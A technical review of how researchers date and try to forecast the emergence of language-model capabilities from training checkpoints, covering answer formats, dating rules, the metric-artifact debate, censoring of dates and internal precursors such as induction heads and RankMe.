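# Predicting when a capability emerges during training from intermediate checkpoints, and how answer formats can spoil the test

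## Checkpoints, skills and the question of when a skill appears

A large language model produces text by predicting what comes next, and it acquires its abilities over a long training run. Developers save copies of the model, called checkpoints, during training. By testing these in order, researchers can see roughly when the model became able to do things such as continue a repeated pattern or answer school science questions. It is much harder to predict when a skill will appear from only the early checkpoints, in which it does not yet show.

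### Training, step by step

Pretraining is the first and by far the longest stage. At the start the weights, the adjustable numbers that determine the network's output, are random. Text enters the network as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each position the network assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Trott, in *How a model got its weights*, gives the example "I like my coffee with cream and": a good model puts a high probability on "sugar". The loss measures the error. For one token it is

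loss = −ln p(next token | preceding tokens),

so a probability of 0.5 for the right token costs 0.69 and a probability of 0.01 costs 4.61. The loss that developers watch is an average over very many tokens.

In one training step, the network processes a batch of text and the training program adjusts all the weights slightly to lower the loss. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved at a known step. In *Pythia*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) trained a family of models on batches of 1,024 sequences, each 2,048 tokens long. Every step therefore covered 2,097,152 tokens, and multiplying a checkpoint's step number by that figure gives the number of tokens processed up to that point.

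Many developers now add a second, shorter stage of training. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues, 2025) calls it mid-training and reports using 5–10% of the computation for it, with data drawn from selected web pages, reference material and synthetic mathematics problems. Fine-tuning changes the model's weights through further training on a smaller set of examples, usually of one task or one style of answering. Few-shot prompting puts a few solved examples before the real question so that the model continues the pattern, with no change to its weights.

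### One question in three answer formats

*OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024), a standard for testing language models, uses a grade-school question to show how much freedom a tester has: "Earth's core is primarily composed of which of the following materials?" The options are basalt, iron, magma and quartz.

| Answer format | What the model receives | What counts as right |
|---|---|---|
| Letter scoring | The question, the four options labelled A to D, then "Answer:" | Of the four letters, B has the highest probability |
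| Cloze scoring | The question, then "Answer:", with no list of options | "iron" scores higher than "basalt", "magma" and "quartz", each tried in turn |
| Free answer | The question, reworded so that it needs no list | The text that the model writes matches "iron" |

The names of these formats vary between papers. *OLMES* calls the first one "multiple-choice formulation", while *Models Know Models Best* (2026), which compares the first two formats across 22 models, calls it "symbol-based" evaluation.

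Cloze scoring favors short answers, because longer text tends to be less probable. Testers commonly correct for this by dividing the log probability of each answer by its length in characters. Another correction is to compute ln[P(answer | question) / P(answer | "Answer:")], which measures how much the question raises the answer's probability compared with the prompt "Answer:" alone. Neither correction helps with an option such as "none of the above", which makes no sense without the list of options.

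Chance level is the score expected from blind guessing, which is 25% with four options and close to zero for a free answer. A model that scores at chance may still have learned much of the material. Gu and colleagues tested the 7-billion-parameter model OLMo-7B-0424 throughout training on MMLU, a four-option exam covering 57 subjects. Under letter scoring, it stayed at chance until about 400 billion tokens, though cloze scoring of the same questions on the same checkpoints already gave a clear signal. The letter score then climbed past the cloze score, which levelled off. Small models can stay at chance for much longer. *OPEN-1B* (2026) gives a letter-scored MMLU result of 26.9% for OLMo 2 1B after four trillion tokens.

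Cloze scoring can also lower a model's score. On a harder set of science questions, Llama3-70B, a far stronger model, scored 93.7% with letters and 69.0% with cloze. Scores on free answers can differ from both. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports 69.4 for its 7-billion-parameter model on a set of factual questions with options listed, and 32.6 on the original version without them. Some of that gap comes from guessing, and some from the difference between recognising a fact and recalling it.

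A test score depends on both the skill and the ability to answer in the required format. When the score jumps between two checkpoints, either may have changed. Training data that happens to contain the format can be enough to cause the jump, an effect called format leakage.

### Emergence within a run and across sizes

Researchers use "emergence" in two senses. The older sense applies to finished models of different sizes, where small ones score near zero on a task and the score rises sharply beyond some size. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) use this sense in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*. They try to predict from current models that score at chance whether the next generation will do better, and they report success in some cases for models with up to four times the training compute.

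The other use concerns a single model as it trains. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) defines emergence for one prompt at a time. A capability has emerged if the model's most likely next token at the final checkpoint is the correct one. The researchers then search the earlier checkpoints for the first one where this was true. This gives the emergence date, the step or token count at which a model first meets a stated criterion. They tested ten existing copies of each size of Pythia model, each trained from different random starting weights (a different seed). On a task of continuing a repeated sequence of numbers, some of the smallest models never succeeded, while all ten did at 160 million and 410 million parameters. The emergence date varied between seeds and was earlier on average for larger models.

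Results of one kind do not automatically hold for the other, because a half-trained large model differs from a finished small one. It has more weights and has seen less text, and its learning rate, the size of each adjustment, is still higher than it will be at the end. Some changes are also largely absent in small models. In *Pythia*, Biderman and colleagues found that after step 65,000, about 45% of the way through training, accuracy began to depend on how often the relevant terms occurred in the training data. This happened in models of 2.8 billion parameters or more but was largely absent in smaller ones, so someone studying only the smaller models would have missed it. Models can also lose a skill during training. *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers* (2026) describes a hard task on which the 410-million-parameter Pythia model reached 28% at step 100,000 and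 later fell to 4%.

Other quantities do carry over from small models to larger ones. The same work ranked seven benchmarks by a measure of the model's internal activity, and the ranking was identical at 160 million and 410 million parameters and nearly identical at 2.8 billion. Researchers therefore have to check separately for each quantity whether a small model is a useful guide.

### Dating, detecting, forecasting

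Suppose a skill meets its criterion at step 40,000 of a 143,000-step run. Someone dating the skill afterwards can use every checkpoint, including later ones that show whether the rise lasted. Someone trying to detect it as it appears has only the checkpoints up to that moment, and might have to decide at step 41,000 whether one good score reflects a real improvement. A forecaster has to commit before the skill appears. A forecast made at step 20,000 would have a lead time of 20,000 steps, or about 42 billion tokens at Pythia's batch size.

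Much published work dates the appearance of a skill without showing that it could have been forecast. Even if an internal measurement moved before the skill appeared in every run a researcher examined, the researcher picked runs in which the skill did appear. The same measurement may move in runs where the skill never appears. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) lists four requirements for a scored forecast: a date stated in advance, an honest margin of uncertainty, a lead time measured at a known rate of false alarms, and a final trial with the method fixed beforehand. The paper claims that no earlier work met all four.

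### The public checkpoint series

All of these tasks require checkpoints, and for a long time outsiders had few. In their survey for *Pythia*, Biderman and colleagues found that other public model families offered at most 30 per model, and one well-known family only two. They released 154 for each of 16 models. The models come in eight sizes from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, with one set trained on a public text collection called the Pile and a second on a copy with near-duplicates removed. They saved checkpoints at step 0, at ten early steps that double from 1 to 512, and at every thousandth step up to 143,000, or about 300 billion tokens. Within each set, all the models saw the same data in the same order, and researchers can look up exactly which text preceded any checkpoint.

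The Allen Institute for AI's OLMo models extend this to longer and more modern runs. *OLMo* (2024) documents the first release, which had more than 500 checkpoints at intervals of 1,000 steps and tools for inspecting the data used at each one. OLMo 2 added thousands more. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) uses a dense early series of 37 checkpoints from the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, one every 1,000 steps from 0 to 36,000. With Olmo 3, the institute published the intermediate checkpoints and data of every stage, including mid-training. These are useful for studying the effects of format because Ettinger and colleagues deliberately kept structured question-and-answer data out of pretraining and added it in later stages.

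Pythia is well suited to controlled comparisons across model sizes, but it looks like a poor choice for studying how a model learns to handle lettered options. Its runs end at 300 billion tokens, and OLMo-7B-0424 needed about 400 billion before letter scoring gave any signal. The two were trained on different data, so these figures are not strictly comparable.

Few studies use every checkpoint, because testing costs money. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) uses 27 of Pythia's 154 checkpoints. After step 3,000, these are 10,000 steps, or 21 billion tokens, apart. If a skill appears between two of them, its exact timing is unknown, which statisticians call censoring.

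### Why anyone wants a forecast

Developers can already predict a model's final loss reasonably well from its size and compute budget, and they use the prediction to plan runs and to notice early when one is going wrong. Skills are harder to predict, because the loss is an average over everything the model is learning and can fall smoothly while a particular ability appears suddenly. In *Position*, Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) argue for studying training itself and not just finished models. They say better forecasts would let a developer abandon a doomed run, or change the data mixture before an unwanted behaviour sets in. They take seriously the objection that trial, error and repairs after training have worked very well so far, but reply that such repairs give no warning of the next failure.

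If a model might acquire a dangerous ability partway through a training run, safety researchers want to know beforehand, while there is still time to prepare tests and safeguards or stop the run.

### The memorisation forecast of 2023

In *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models*, Biderman, Prashanth and colleagues (2023) made an early attempt to forecast memorisation from checkpoints. They tested whether engineers could predict, before a large model finished training, which passages of its training data it would recite, since these might contain private details. They counted a passage as memorised if the model, given 32 tokens of it, reproduced the next 32 exactly. They predicted that the finished model would have memorised every passage that a checkpoint or a smaller model had memorised. Precision is the share of these predictions that came true. Recall is the share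 of the finished model's memorised passages that were predicted, and it matters more here because the finished model can leak the passages that the forecast missed.

The first version of *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models* reported that intermediate checkpoints predicted the final model's memorisation better than smaller, fully trained models did. The team later traced the checkpoints' high recall to an error in its analysis code and published corrected figures. The paper's page on the website of EleutherAI, the research group behind Pythia, still carries the original claim. The table below gives some of the corrected figures for the 12-billion-parameter model. Its compute column uses the paper's formula, in which compute is proportional to parameters times tokens.

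| Predictor | Share of the final model's compute | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished 1.4B model | 12% | 0.926 | 0.554 |
| 12B checkpoint, early | 16% | 0.918 | 0.500 |
| Finished 6.9B model | 58% | 0.884 | 0.795 |
| 12B checkpoint, past halfway | 58% | 0.911 | 0.711 |

With similar compute, the smaller finished model now has the better recall. The comparison is a little rough, since the authors seem to have looked only at the first 23 million training sequences for the checkpoints. But the result agrees with their revised conclusion that, from about a tenth of the full compute budget upwards, the smallest model trained with a given amount of compute is the best predictor. The 2026 position paper by Biderman and colleagues still repeats the old claim in one passage, and in another calls the method insufficient and the problem open.

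Even the original claim was only about whether the finished model would recite a passage, not when in training it would become able to. It also involved no answer format in the usual sense, since the model only had to continue a text. Later results on early signals are somewhat more encouraging. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) finds that prediction starts to succeed around step 10,000 of Pythia's 143,000 and for most models peaks soon after. In the larger models it studied (up to 6.9 billion parameters), the loss alone was a weaker guide, and recovering part of the early signal required measurements taken from the weight updates.

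## How an emergence date is read from a series of checkpoints

A researcher needs a rule to turn a series of checkpoint scores into an emergence date, which is a single step number. Several rules are in use, and they can give dates thousands of steps apart for the same run. In an invented example, a run has a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. The score is 0 through step 3,000, then 2.5, 1.6, 6, 9 and 10 at steps 4,000 to 8,000. It stays at 10 after that, except for one outlier of 24 at step 90,000.

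| Rule | Emergence date in the invented run |
|---|---|
| First score of at least 2 | Step 4,000 |
| Score of at least 2, held for two evaluations | Step 6,000 |
| Half of the run's own maximum | Step 6,000 without the freak reading, step 90,000 with it |
| First bend of a fitted curve | Between steps 3,000 and 4,000 |

### Thresholds, fractions, first successes and bends

An absolute threshold is the simplest rule, but luck can trigger it. On 100 four-option questions, blind guessing gets 34 or more right about 3% of the time. Over Pythia's 154 checkpoints, a tester would expect about four such scores from a model that had learned nothing. Researchers therefore often require the score to hold over consecutive checkpoints. In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe measures copy advantage, which is how much better a model predicts a random sequence when the sequence repeats. For the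 models he trained himself, he requires an advantage of 2 nats (the units of the loss) at two consecutive evaluations. An advantage of that size makes the right token about seven times as probable. In *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers*, Billa requires 50% accuracy at three consecutive checkpoints. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) also uses three, but requires accuracy to reach 0.55 or 0.05 above its value at step 0, whichever is higher.

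Waiting to see whether the score holds delays dating emergence in a live run, and it only partly guards against lucky scores. A model that favors option A at one checkpoint may well favor it at the next, so lucky scores can occur at consecutive checkpoints. The threshold is also a choice. Under Billa's rule, a run that settles at 48% accuracy never gets an emergence date.

Dating emergence by when a score reaches a set fraction of the run's own maximum is unreliable, although it seems to avoid the need to choose an absolute level. Howe chose half of the maximum before he tested five Pythia suites of 70 to 410 million parameters, but a single outlier late in one suite's training made the rule fail. The rule had already failed in his earlier experiments on small networks, and he switched to absolute criteria everywhere. The rule also can't detect a skill as it appears, because the run's maximum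 is unknown until the run ends. And because every run has a maximum, even one that contains only noise, the rule can assign a date to a skill that never formed.

*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* dates emergence to the first checkpoint whose most likely next token is correct. Baherwani and colleagues assumed that a model that gets the prompt right will keep getting it right. This let them use binary search, which tests a checkpoint in the middle, discards the half that cannot contain the change, and repeats. It takes about eight tests instead of 154. They report that the assumption held on their tasks. If a model gains a skill, loses it and regains it, though, the search finds one of the changes and may miss the earliest. Their definition also requires a correct answer at the final checkpoint, so a skill that was learned and then lost by the end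 would count as never having emerged. Each date applies to a single prompt, which they chose because the dates differ slightly between prompts.

*Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) fits three straight segments to the score curve and takes the joint between the first two as the emergence date. If the curve is flat, then steep, then flat again, this joint is where the rise starts. An older rule picks the point of steepest slope, which is partway up the rise. The fit uses the scores from all the checkpoints, so one odd score usually shifts the date less than it would under the older rule. But the fit is only trustworthy once the curve has levelled off, and it gives a date even for a curve that climbs steadily without a bend.

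The held absolute threshold looks like the best of these methods for most purposes. Scores after the next checkpoint or two don't affect the date, and a run in which the capability never emerges usually gets no date.

### How smooth progress can look like a jump

All of these rules take the score at face value. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argue that a sharp jump may be a product of the scoring. Their model starts from a loss per token that falls smoothly as models grow. The probability of getting one token right, p = exp(−loss), then rises smoothly too. But exact-match scoring gives credit only if every token of the answer is right. If errors on different tokens are independent, an answer of L tokens is right with probability

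accuracy ≈ p^L,

while the expected number of wrong tokens is about L(1 − p), a straight line in p. For a five-token answer:

| Per-token accuracy | Exact match | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.03 | 2.5 |
| 0.8 | 0.33 | 1.0 |
| 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.25 |

The independence assumption is false, as Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge, but the curves it produces resemble the published jumps. The same arithmetic applies to checkpoints of one run because it isn't specific to model size.

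Answer length can also shift an emergence date. Suppose the criterion is 50% exact match. A model meets it at a per-token accuracy of 0.5 for one-token answers, 0.87 for five-token answers and 0.93 for ten-token answers. Two tests of the same skill would therefore give different dates if one required longer answers, even if the model's per-token accuracy rose identically on both.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested the idea on the GPT-3 family by having the models multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers. Under exact match, accuracy rose sharply with model size when the answer had four or five digits. When they rescored the same outputs by token edit distance, which counts the tokens that need changing, the rise became gradual. They also found that more than 92% of the emergent abilities other researchers had claimed on BIG-Bench, a large public collection of tasks, appeared under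 one of two scoring rules. The first is exact match. The second, which includes letter scoring, gives a mark only if the correct option has the highest probability.

"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" also attributes apparently sudden emergence to small test sets. With 100 questions, the lowest score above zero is 1%, so a model with a true success rate of 0.1% will usually score zero. On a larger set of arithmetic problems generated for the paper, even the smallest models in the family tested scored above chance.

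Billa found the same divergence within training runs. He trained small networks on eight artificial tasks, such as sorting and addition, and tracked both accuracy and the log probability of the right answer. Log probability crossed its midpoint 3 to 15 times earlier than accuracy crossed 50%, when accuracy was typically between 0 and 15%. Billa dates acquisition by accuracy because, he argues, a network that is nearly always wrong cannot yet do the task. That seems right for dating the event itself, but log probability is still worth recording because it changes first. For the Pythia models he had to use log probability, because accuracy was not always well defined on his test sets, so his Pythia dates and his small-network dates mean different things.

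### Replies to the metric argument

A smoother score is not necessarily a better measure of the skill. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, uses the example of 4237 + 5487 = 9724. If a model answers 2724, token edit distance counts it as a near miss because only one token is wrong, though the answer is off by 7,000. Windows on Theory's *Emergent abilities and grokking* makes a related point about an athlete training to clear a one-meter hurdle, whose chance of success rises suddenly even though the height of the jump increases gradually. Many real tasks are similar, since a long chain of reasoning can fail at any step. Often nobody knows beforehand how to break the task into parts and track progress on each. So the metric argument can explain a jump without making it easier to predict.

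*Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) keeps the original pass-or-fail criterion but measures the success rate more finely. Its method, PassUntil, samples answers to a question until r of them pass, where r is 1 or 2, then estimates the success rate by dividing r by the number of samples drawn. With r = 1, a model that first passes on its 20,000th attempt scores 0.00005, where an ordinary test would show zero. Sampling stops at about 100,000 attempts.

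At this resolution, much of the apparent flatness disappears. Hu and colleagues fitted success rates from models of 0.03 to 1.5 billion parameters and used the fit to predict those of a 2.4-billion-parameter model. On a set of programming problems, they predicted 0.05987 and measured 0.05990. They advertise this result, which was the best of four. On a task of guessing films from emoji, they predicted 0.0031 and measured 0.0026, an error of about 19%. In five of eight tests of unusual patterns taught by example, better resolution showed a curve instead of a jump, but the success rate rose faster with model size than their scaling formula allows, so the formula could not extrapolate it. The other three tests lacked usable readings for the smallest models even after 100,000 tries.

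PassUntil only works on tasks that a model can't pass by guessing, so it cannot recover a weak signal from an exam scored by answer letter. Hu and colleagues had to remove films with titles such as "it" from the emoji task because a model could guess them by chance. They also compared finished models of different sizes. Applying the method to successive checkpoints should be possible, but it would take a lot of computation in the part of the run that matters most, because measuring a success rate of one in 50,000 takes about 50,000 samples per question.

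Some jumps still appear when the metric changes. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) showed three text-generation tasks on which the jump appeared under every available score, including ones that give partial credit. This evidence is limited because Schaeffer and colleagues class at least one partial-credit score of this family as sharp itself. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) provides stronger evidence. Its researchers trained models on addition from many random seeds and scored each by the highest loss on any token of the answer, which has no threshold. The seeds still fell into separate clusters, so thresholds alone had not produced the split between success and failure.

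In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained models of 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on up to three trillion tokens and tested a checkpoint about every 43 billion tokens. On MMLU and a Chinese exam called C-Eval, all three models stayed at chance until their pretraining loss fell to about 2.2, then improved. Performance on two sets of mathematical word problems began to improve at the same loss. When they rescored the two exams by the probability of the correct answer, which is a continuous measure, improvement still began at that loss.

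They also tried the Brier score, which adds up the squared gaps between the probability of each option and the truth (1 for the correct option, 0 for the others). It too improved before the bend, but a Brier score can improve just because the model becomes less confident in wrong answers. Among models that don't know the answer to a four-option question, one that puts all its confidence in a wrong option scores 2, and one that spreads its probability evenly scores 0.75.

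So the mirage argument does not explain away every jump. It is less clear what changed in the models of Du and colleagues. A continuous score still depends on the answer format, because a model that has not learned to use lettered options will put no extra probability on the right one, however fine the measurement. Du and colleagues do have some evidence against this explanation. Scores on RACE, a reading test with a similar multiple-choice format and solved examples in the prompt, improved from the start, and they attribute the difference to difficulty. But RACE supplies the passage that contains the answer, so the two tests differ in more than difficulty.

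### When a flat average hides movement

A score can also stay flat before the jump because two opposite trends cancel out. Wu and Lo (2024), in *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling Behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, compared 56 models on MMLU's 14,042 questions, which they sorted into ten groups by difficulty. As training compute grew, results on the easiest questions improved, worsened, and then improved for good. Results on the hardest questions worsened, then improved. Below the emergence threshold, these trends roughly offset each other, so the average hardly changed. They saw the same pattern to varying degrees on five other datasets.

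Hard questions may include a tempting wrong answer. For example, one question is where heat does *not* flow from, according to the second law of thermodynamics. On average, the smaller models gave a probability of 0.29 to the answer that would be right without the "not", and 0.18 to the correct one. A model that has learned some physics but misses the "not" does worse than one that guesses.

Part of the pattern may come from how the questions were sorted. Wu and Lo define a question's difficulty by how the models below the threshold scored on it. If the weakest models spread their probability evenly and slightly stronger ones guess with more confidence, lucky guesses will land in the "easy" group and unlucky ones in the "hard" group, so the groups' scores will diverge even if no model has learned anything. For example, one obscure question in the easiest group asks roughly how many Americans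 supported the Social Security Act in 1935, and the small models may simply have favored option A. Sorting would not explain why scores on the easy questions turn upwards again close to the threshold, so part of the pattern is probably real. It may not carry over unchanged to a single run, since the comparison was between finished models. Still, it is a good reason to look at scores by group when dating a skill, before concluding that nothing changes during a flat stretch.

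### Dates between, before and after the checkpoints

The spacing of the checkpoints limits how precisely an emergence date can be known, even when the score and the dating rule are perfect. The date is interval-censored if the capability emerged between two checkpoints, left-censored if it emerged before the first, and right-censored if it had not emerged by the last.

Pythia shows how much the spacing matters. Howe found that all five suites acquired the ability to continue a repeated sequence between the same two checkpoints. By the batch size that Biderman and colleagues give, these are

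512 × 2,097,152 ≈ 1.07 billion tokens and 1,000 × 2,097,152 ≈ 2.10 billion tokens.

In the readings Howe quotes, copy advantage was 0.022 nats at the earlier checkpoint and 9.7 nats at the later one. The public checkpoints don't show when it crossed 2 nats, so the date is known only to within a factor of about two. Howe takes the agreement between suites as consistent with the view that batch size and context length, which all five share, determine the date. It is, but one suite could have crossed at step 550 and another at step 990 without the public checkpoints showing the difference.

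The OLMo checkpoints that Howe tested are further apart. The first generation crossed the threshold somewhere between 8 and 12 billion tokens, and OLMo 2 somewhere between 1 and 21 billion.

Baherwani and colleagues report the midpoint of the gap between checkpoints as the emergence date. This is harmless between steps 100,000 and 101,000, where the error is at most 0.5%. But if the gap runs from step 512 to step 1,000, the midpoint is 756, and the true date could be up to about a third earlier or later. Reporting both ends of the gap is safer.

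Left censoring is a risk for anything a model learns very early. *Learning to Read Out* trained simple classifiers to sort words into 35 categories using the part of the network that converts its internal state into token probabilities. In the 160-million-parameter Pythia model, every category became readable between steps 128 and 1,000, 19 of them at step 256. These dates could be measured only because Pythia's developers saved checkpoints at doubling intervals early in training. If they had saved only every thousandth step, starting at step 1,000, all 35 categories would already have been readable at the first checkpoint.

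Right censoring is easy to mistake for failure. In Billa's experiments, 142 of 144 combinations of task, difficulty and network size met the criterion. The other two involved the smallest and largest networks on the hardest multiplication task. The smallest trained for its full 100,000 steps without reaching 50%. The largest stopped at step 18,000 for lack of computing power, while the networks of intermediate size had needed 43,000 to 56,000 steps. Its run therefore provides almost no evidence about whether it could learn the task. Strictly, the smallest network's run is also censored, at step 100,000, but its failure is more informative because it trained for so long.

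Leaving such runs out of an average makes a skill seem to emerge earlier than it does, because it removes the slow runs. This matters when comparing model sizes, because small models fail more often. Survival analysis, the branch of statistics that medical researchers use to study times to relapse or death, has standard methods for all three kinds of censoring, and they apply here with little change.

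### Skills that come and go

An emergence date doesn't show whether the model keeps the skill. In Howe's sweep, the smallest Pythia model, with 70 million parameters, reached an induction score of 0.93 but had fallen to 0.36 by 67 billion tokens. The score measures how strongly the best attention head attends to the token that followed the previous occurrence of the current token, which is how models usually continue a repeated pattern. The drop came by about step 32,000, less than a quarter of the way through Pythia's full run, although Howe calls it late in training. A threshold rule would date the skill to the first thousand steps and would not record the later loss.

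The blog post *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (Wen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports much sharper changes in large models. One test shows the model three solved additions and subtractions whose answers are 1, 2 and 3, then asks for 68 − 60. A model that continues the pattern answers 4, and one that subtracts answers 8. The 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model scored 81% after 2.17 trillion tokens, 0% after 2.19 trillion and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion. The post reports similar switching in a second model family, Apertus, and in other tests, including one where the examples in the prompt reversed the usual labels for positive and negative film reviews.

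Wen and colleagues ruled out several simple explanations. The switches also appear in the difference between the probabilities of the right and wrong answers, so the accuracy threshold did not create them. Training a checkpoint for one more step barely changed its behavior, even with a very high learning rate. Averaging the weights of five successive checkpoints reduced the swings but did not remove them. On ten ordinary datasets, including mathematical word problems and general knowledge, the same models improved smoothly. Wen and colleagues think that general methods and shallow habits compete for limited capacity, and that the data in each stretch of training determines which prevails. As some support for this, they could stabilize either kind of behavior by choosing the data, though they describe that experiment as preliminary.

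The spacing of checkpoints also affects the emergence date. Someone who tested Olmo 3 only at 2.17 and 2.21 trillion tokens would see scores of 81% and 81.7% and conclude that the skill was stable. These scores would also satisfy a rule that requires the score to hold for two evaluations. But someone who tested only at 2.19 trillion tokens would conclude that the skill had not yet emerged.

These tests deliberately pit a tempting pattern against the correct method, so they measure which one the model follows, and the model can presumably still subtract at 2.19 trillion tokens. A single emergence date is still a fair description for ordinary benchmarks, where the curves were smooth. For a skill that competes with another habit, it is better to report the first sustained crossing along with the share of later checkpoints that still meet the criterion.

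The swings can also matter after pretraining. Wen and colleagues fine-tuned two Olmo 3 checkpoints on mathematics, one from 4.5 trillion tokens that had done well on their tests and one from 4.9 trillion that had done badly. After fine-tuning, the earlier checkpoint did much better than the later one on GPQA, a set of hard science questions.

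## Signals inside the model that appear before the skill

A score that stays at chance until the skill appears can't help predict when that will happen, so researchers look inside the network for earlier changes, called precursors. A useful precursor must also produce few false alarms and appear a fairly consistent time before the skill.

### How induction works

Induction is the ability to continue a repeated pattern. Given the token sequence K 7 Q 2 K, a model with this skill gives 7 a high probability as the next token, because 7 followed K earlier. Howe dated when induction emerged in the Pythia and OLMo checkpoints, and its mechanism is unusually well understood.

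Two attention heads perform this task. At each position in the text, an attention head assigns weights to that position and the earlier ones, then copies information from the positions with the largest weights. Heads in later layers can use the output of heads in earlier layers.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | K | 7 | Q | 2 | K |
| Mark written by the earlier head | none | "after K" | "after 7" | "after Q" | "after 2" |

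At every position, the earlier head attends to the previous token and records it. Position 2 then holds its own token, 7, and a mark showing that it came after K. At position 5 the current token is K, so the later head attends to the position marked "after K", position 2, and copies its 7 into the prediction. This procedure doesn't depend on what K and 7 are, so it also works on random sequences.

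The later head has nothing to match until the earlier one, known as a previous-token head, has made its marks, so the previous-token head is a natural precursor. It is also easy to measure. The tester runs any text through a checkpoint and records how much weight each head gives to the preceding token. This measurement involves no question or answer format.

A previous-token head is useful for things other than induction, such as predicting a word from the last two words instead of just the last one. A network could therefore form this head and never form the one that completes induction. Counting how often that happens requires training runs in which induction fails to appear. For most skills, nobody knows the parts in advance, so some researchers use general measures that apply to any task.

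### Collapse and recovery in small networks

In *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers*, Billa trained each of his small networks on eight tasks at once: copying, reversing, sorting, comparing two numbers, finding the parity of a string of bits, addition, modular arithmetic and multiplication. Each task had three levels of difficulty. An earlier version of the paper covers five network sizes, from 405,000 to 85 million parameters, and a later one adds a sixth with 151 million. Billa saved 206 checkpoints for each of the smaller networks and 256 for most of the larger ones, including one every 100 steps for the first 10,000 steps.

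His main measure, RankMe, estimates how many dimensions a network uses to represent a task. He ran 200 examples of the task through a checkpoint and collected the hidden states of the final layer, which are the lists of numbers from which the network computes its output. A standard decomposition of these states gives singular values σ₁, σ₂ and so on, which measure how strongly the states extend in each independent direction. With pᵢ as each value's share of their sum,

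RankMe = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ).

If four directions have equal shares, RankMe is 4. If one has 97% and three others have 1% each, it is about 1.2.

In the first 200 to 1,000 steps, RankMe fell sharply for every task at every network size, and then recovered. The networks learned the easy tasks during or soon after the fall and the hard ones (addition, modular arithmetic and multiplication) during the recovery. The lowest value depended on the task. For modular arithmetic it was about 2 at every size. Billa's explanation is that remainders go round in a circle, like the hours on a clock, and a circle fits in two dimensions. For multiplication the lowest value rose with network size. RankMe fell most in the layers nearest the output. In the 25-million-parameter network, it fell to 14.8 in the first layer and 2.3 in the last for modular arithmetic.

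Billa compared RankMe with four other measures. The effective rank of the gradients measures how many different directions individual examples would push the weights in. Gradient covariance rank measures something similar across batches of training data. The largest Hessian eigenvalue is the sharpest curvature of the loss around the current weights. The local learning coefficient estimates the complexity of the loss surface by taking several hundred noisy steps near the current weights and recording how far the loss rises. The table gives the share of cases in which each measure changed before the skill appeared. The figures for every measure except RankMe come from the smallest network.

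| Measure | Earlier version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| RankMe | 71–75% in the two smallest networks, 38% in the three larger ones; 100% on hard tasks | 100% on hard tasks |
| Gradient effective rank | About 62% | 38% |
| Gradient covariance rank | About 50% | 100%, but noisy |
| Largest Hessian eigenvalue | 17%, measured on all tasks together | 100%, measured on each task separately, but noisy |
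| Local learning coefficient | 0 of 24 | No distinct early change |

Some of these changes arise because the two versions define a precursor differently. The earlier version correlates each measure's movements with the score's at various delays, and counts the measure as a precursor if the correlation is strongest when the measure leads. The later version counts a measure as a precursor if its characteristic change, such as RankMe reaching the bottom of its collapse, came before the network acquired the task.

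RankMe's 100% score is much less impressive under the later definition. At the middle level of difficulty, no network learned a hard task before step 2,600, and the collapse was over by about step 1,000. Anything that happens reliably in the first thousand steps would also have scored 100%. The collapse occurred for every task at every size, presumably including the hardest multiplication problems in the smallest network, which never learned them. If so, the collapse was a false alarm in the one case that could have tested Billa's conclusion that RankMe shows whether a capability is coming, though not when.

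The recovery differs between tasks, so it might be a better signal. For addition, RankMe climbed back to between 8 and 12 before the skill appeared, and for multiplication it passed 15. But a task that takes longer to learn also leaves more time for RankMe to recover, and Billa found a strong correlation (0.74) between learning time and recovery. The speed of the recovery did not predict the order in which a network learned its tasks.

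He also tested whether the collapse near the output helps cause the skill. In the smallest network, which has two layers, freezing the output layer for the first 1,000 steps delayed addition by 14,000 steps, while freezing the input layer made it emerge 8,000 steps earlier. These results fit a causal role for the output layer. However, freezing one of two layers disables half the network, and the difference did not appear in a six-layer network. Freezing the output layer even let the smallest network learn the hardest multiplication problems, at step 84,000.

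### Predicting which task comes next

The earlier version of the study tests prediction more directly. Billa compared pairs of tasks in the same network and checked whether their RankMe values at the bottom of the collapse predicted which task the network would learn first.

| Pairs compared | In the right order | Share |
|---|---|---|
| One easy task, one hard | 65 of 70 | 93% |
| Both hard | 9 of 13 | 69% |
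| Both easy | 23 of 44 | 52% |
| Pairs whose order reverses between network sizes | 9 of 35 | 26% |

The 93% has little practical value, because we already know without looking inside a network that multiplication is harder than copying. For pairs of easy tasks, RankMe did about as well as chance. The 69% for hard tasks is based on 13 pairs, with a confidence interval of 46% to 92%.

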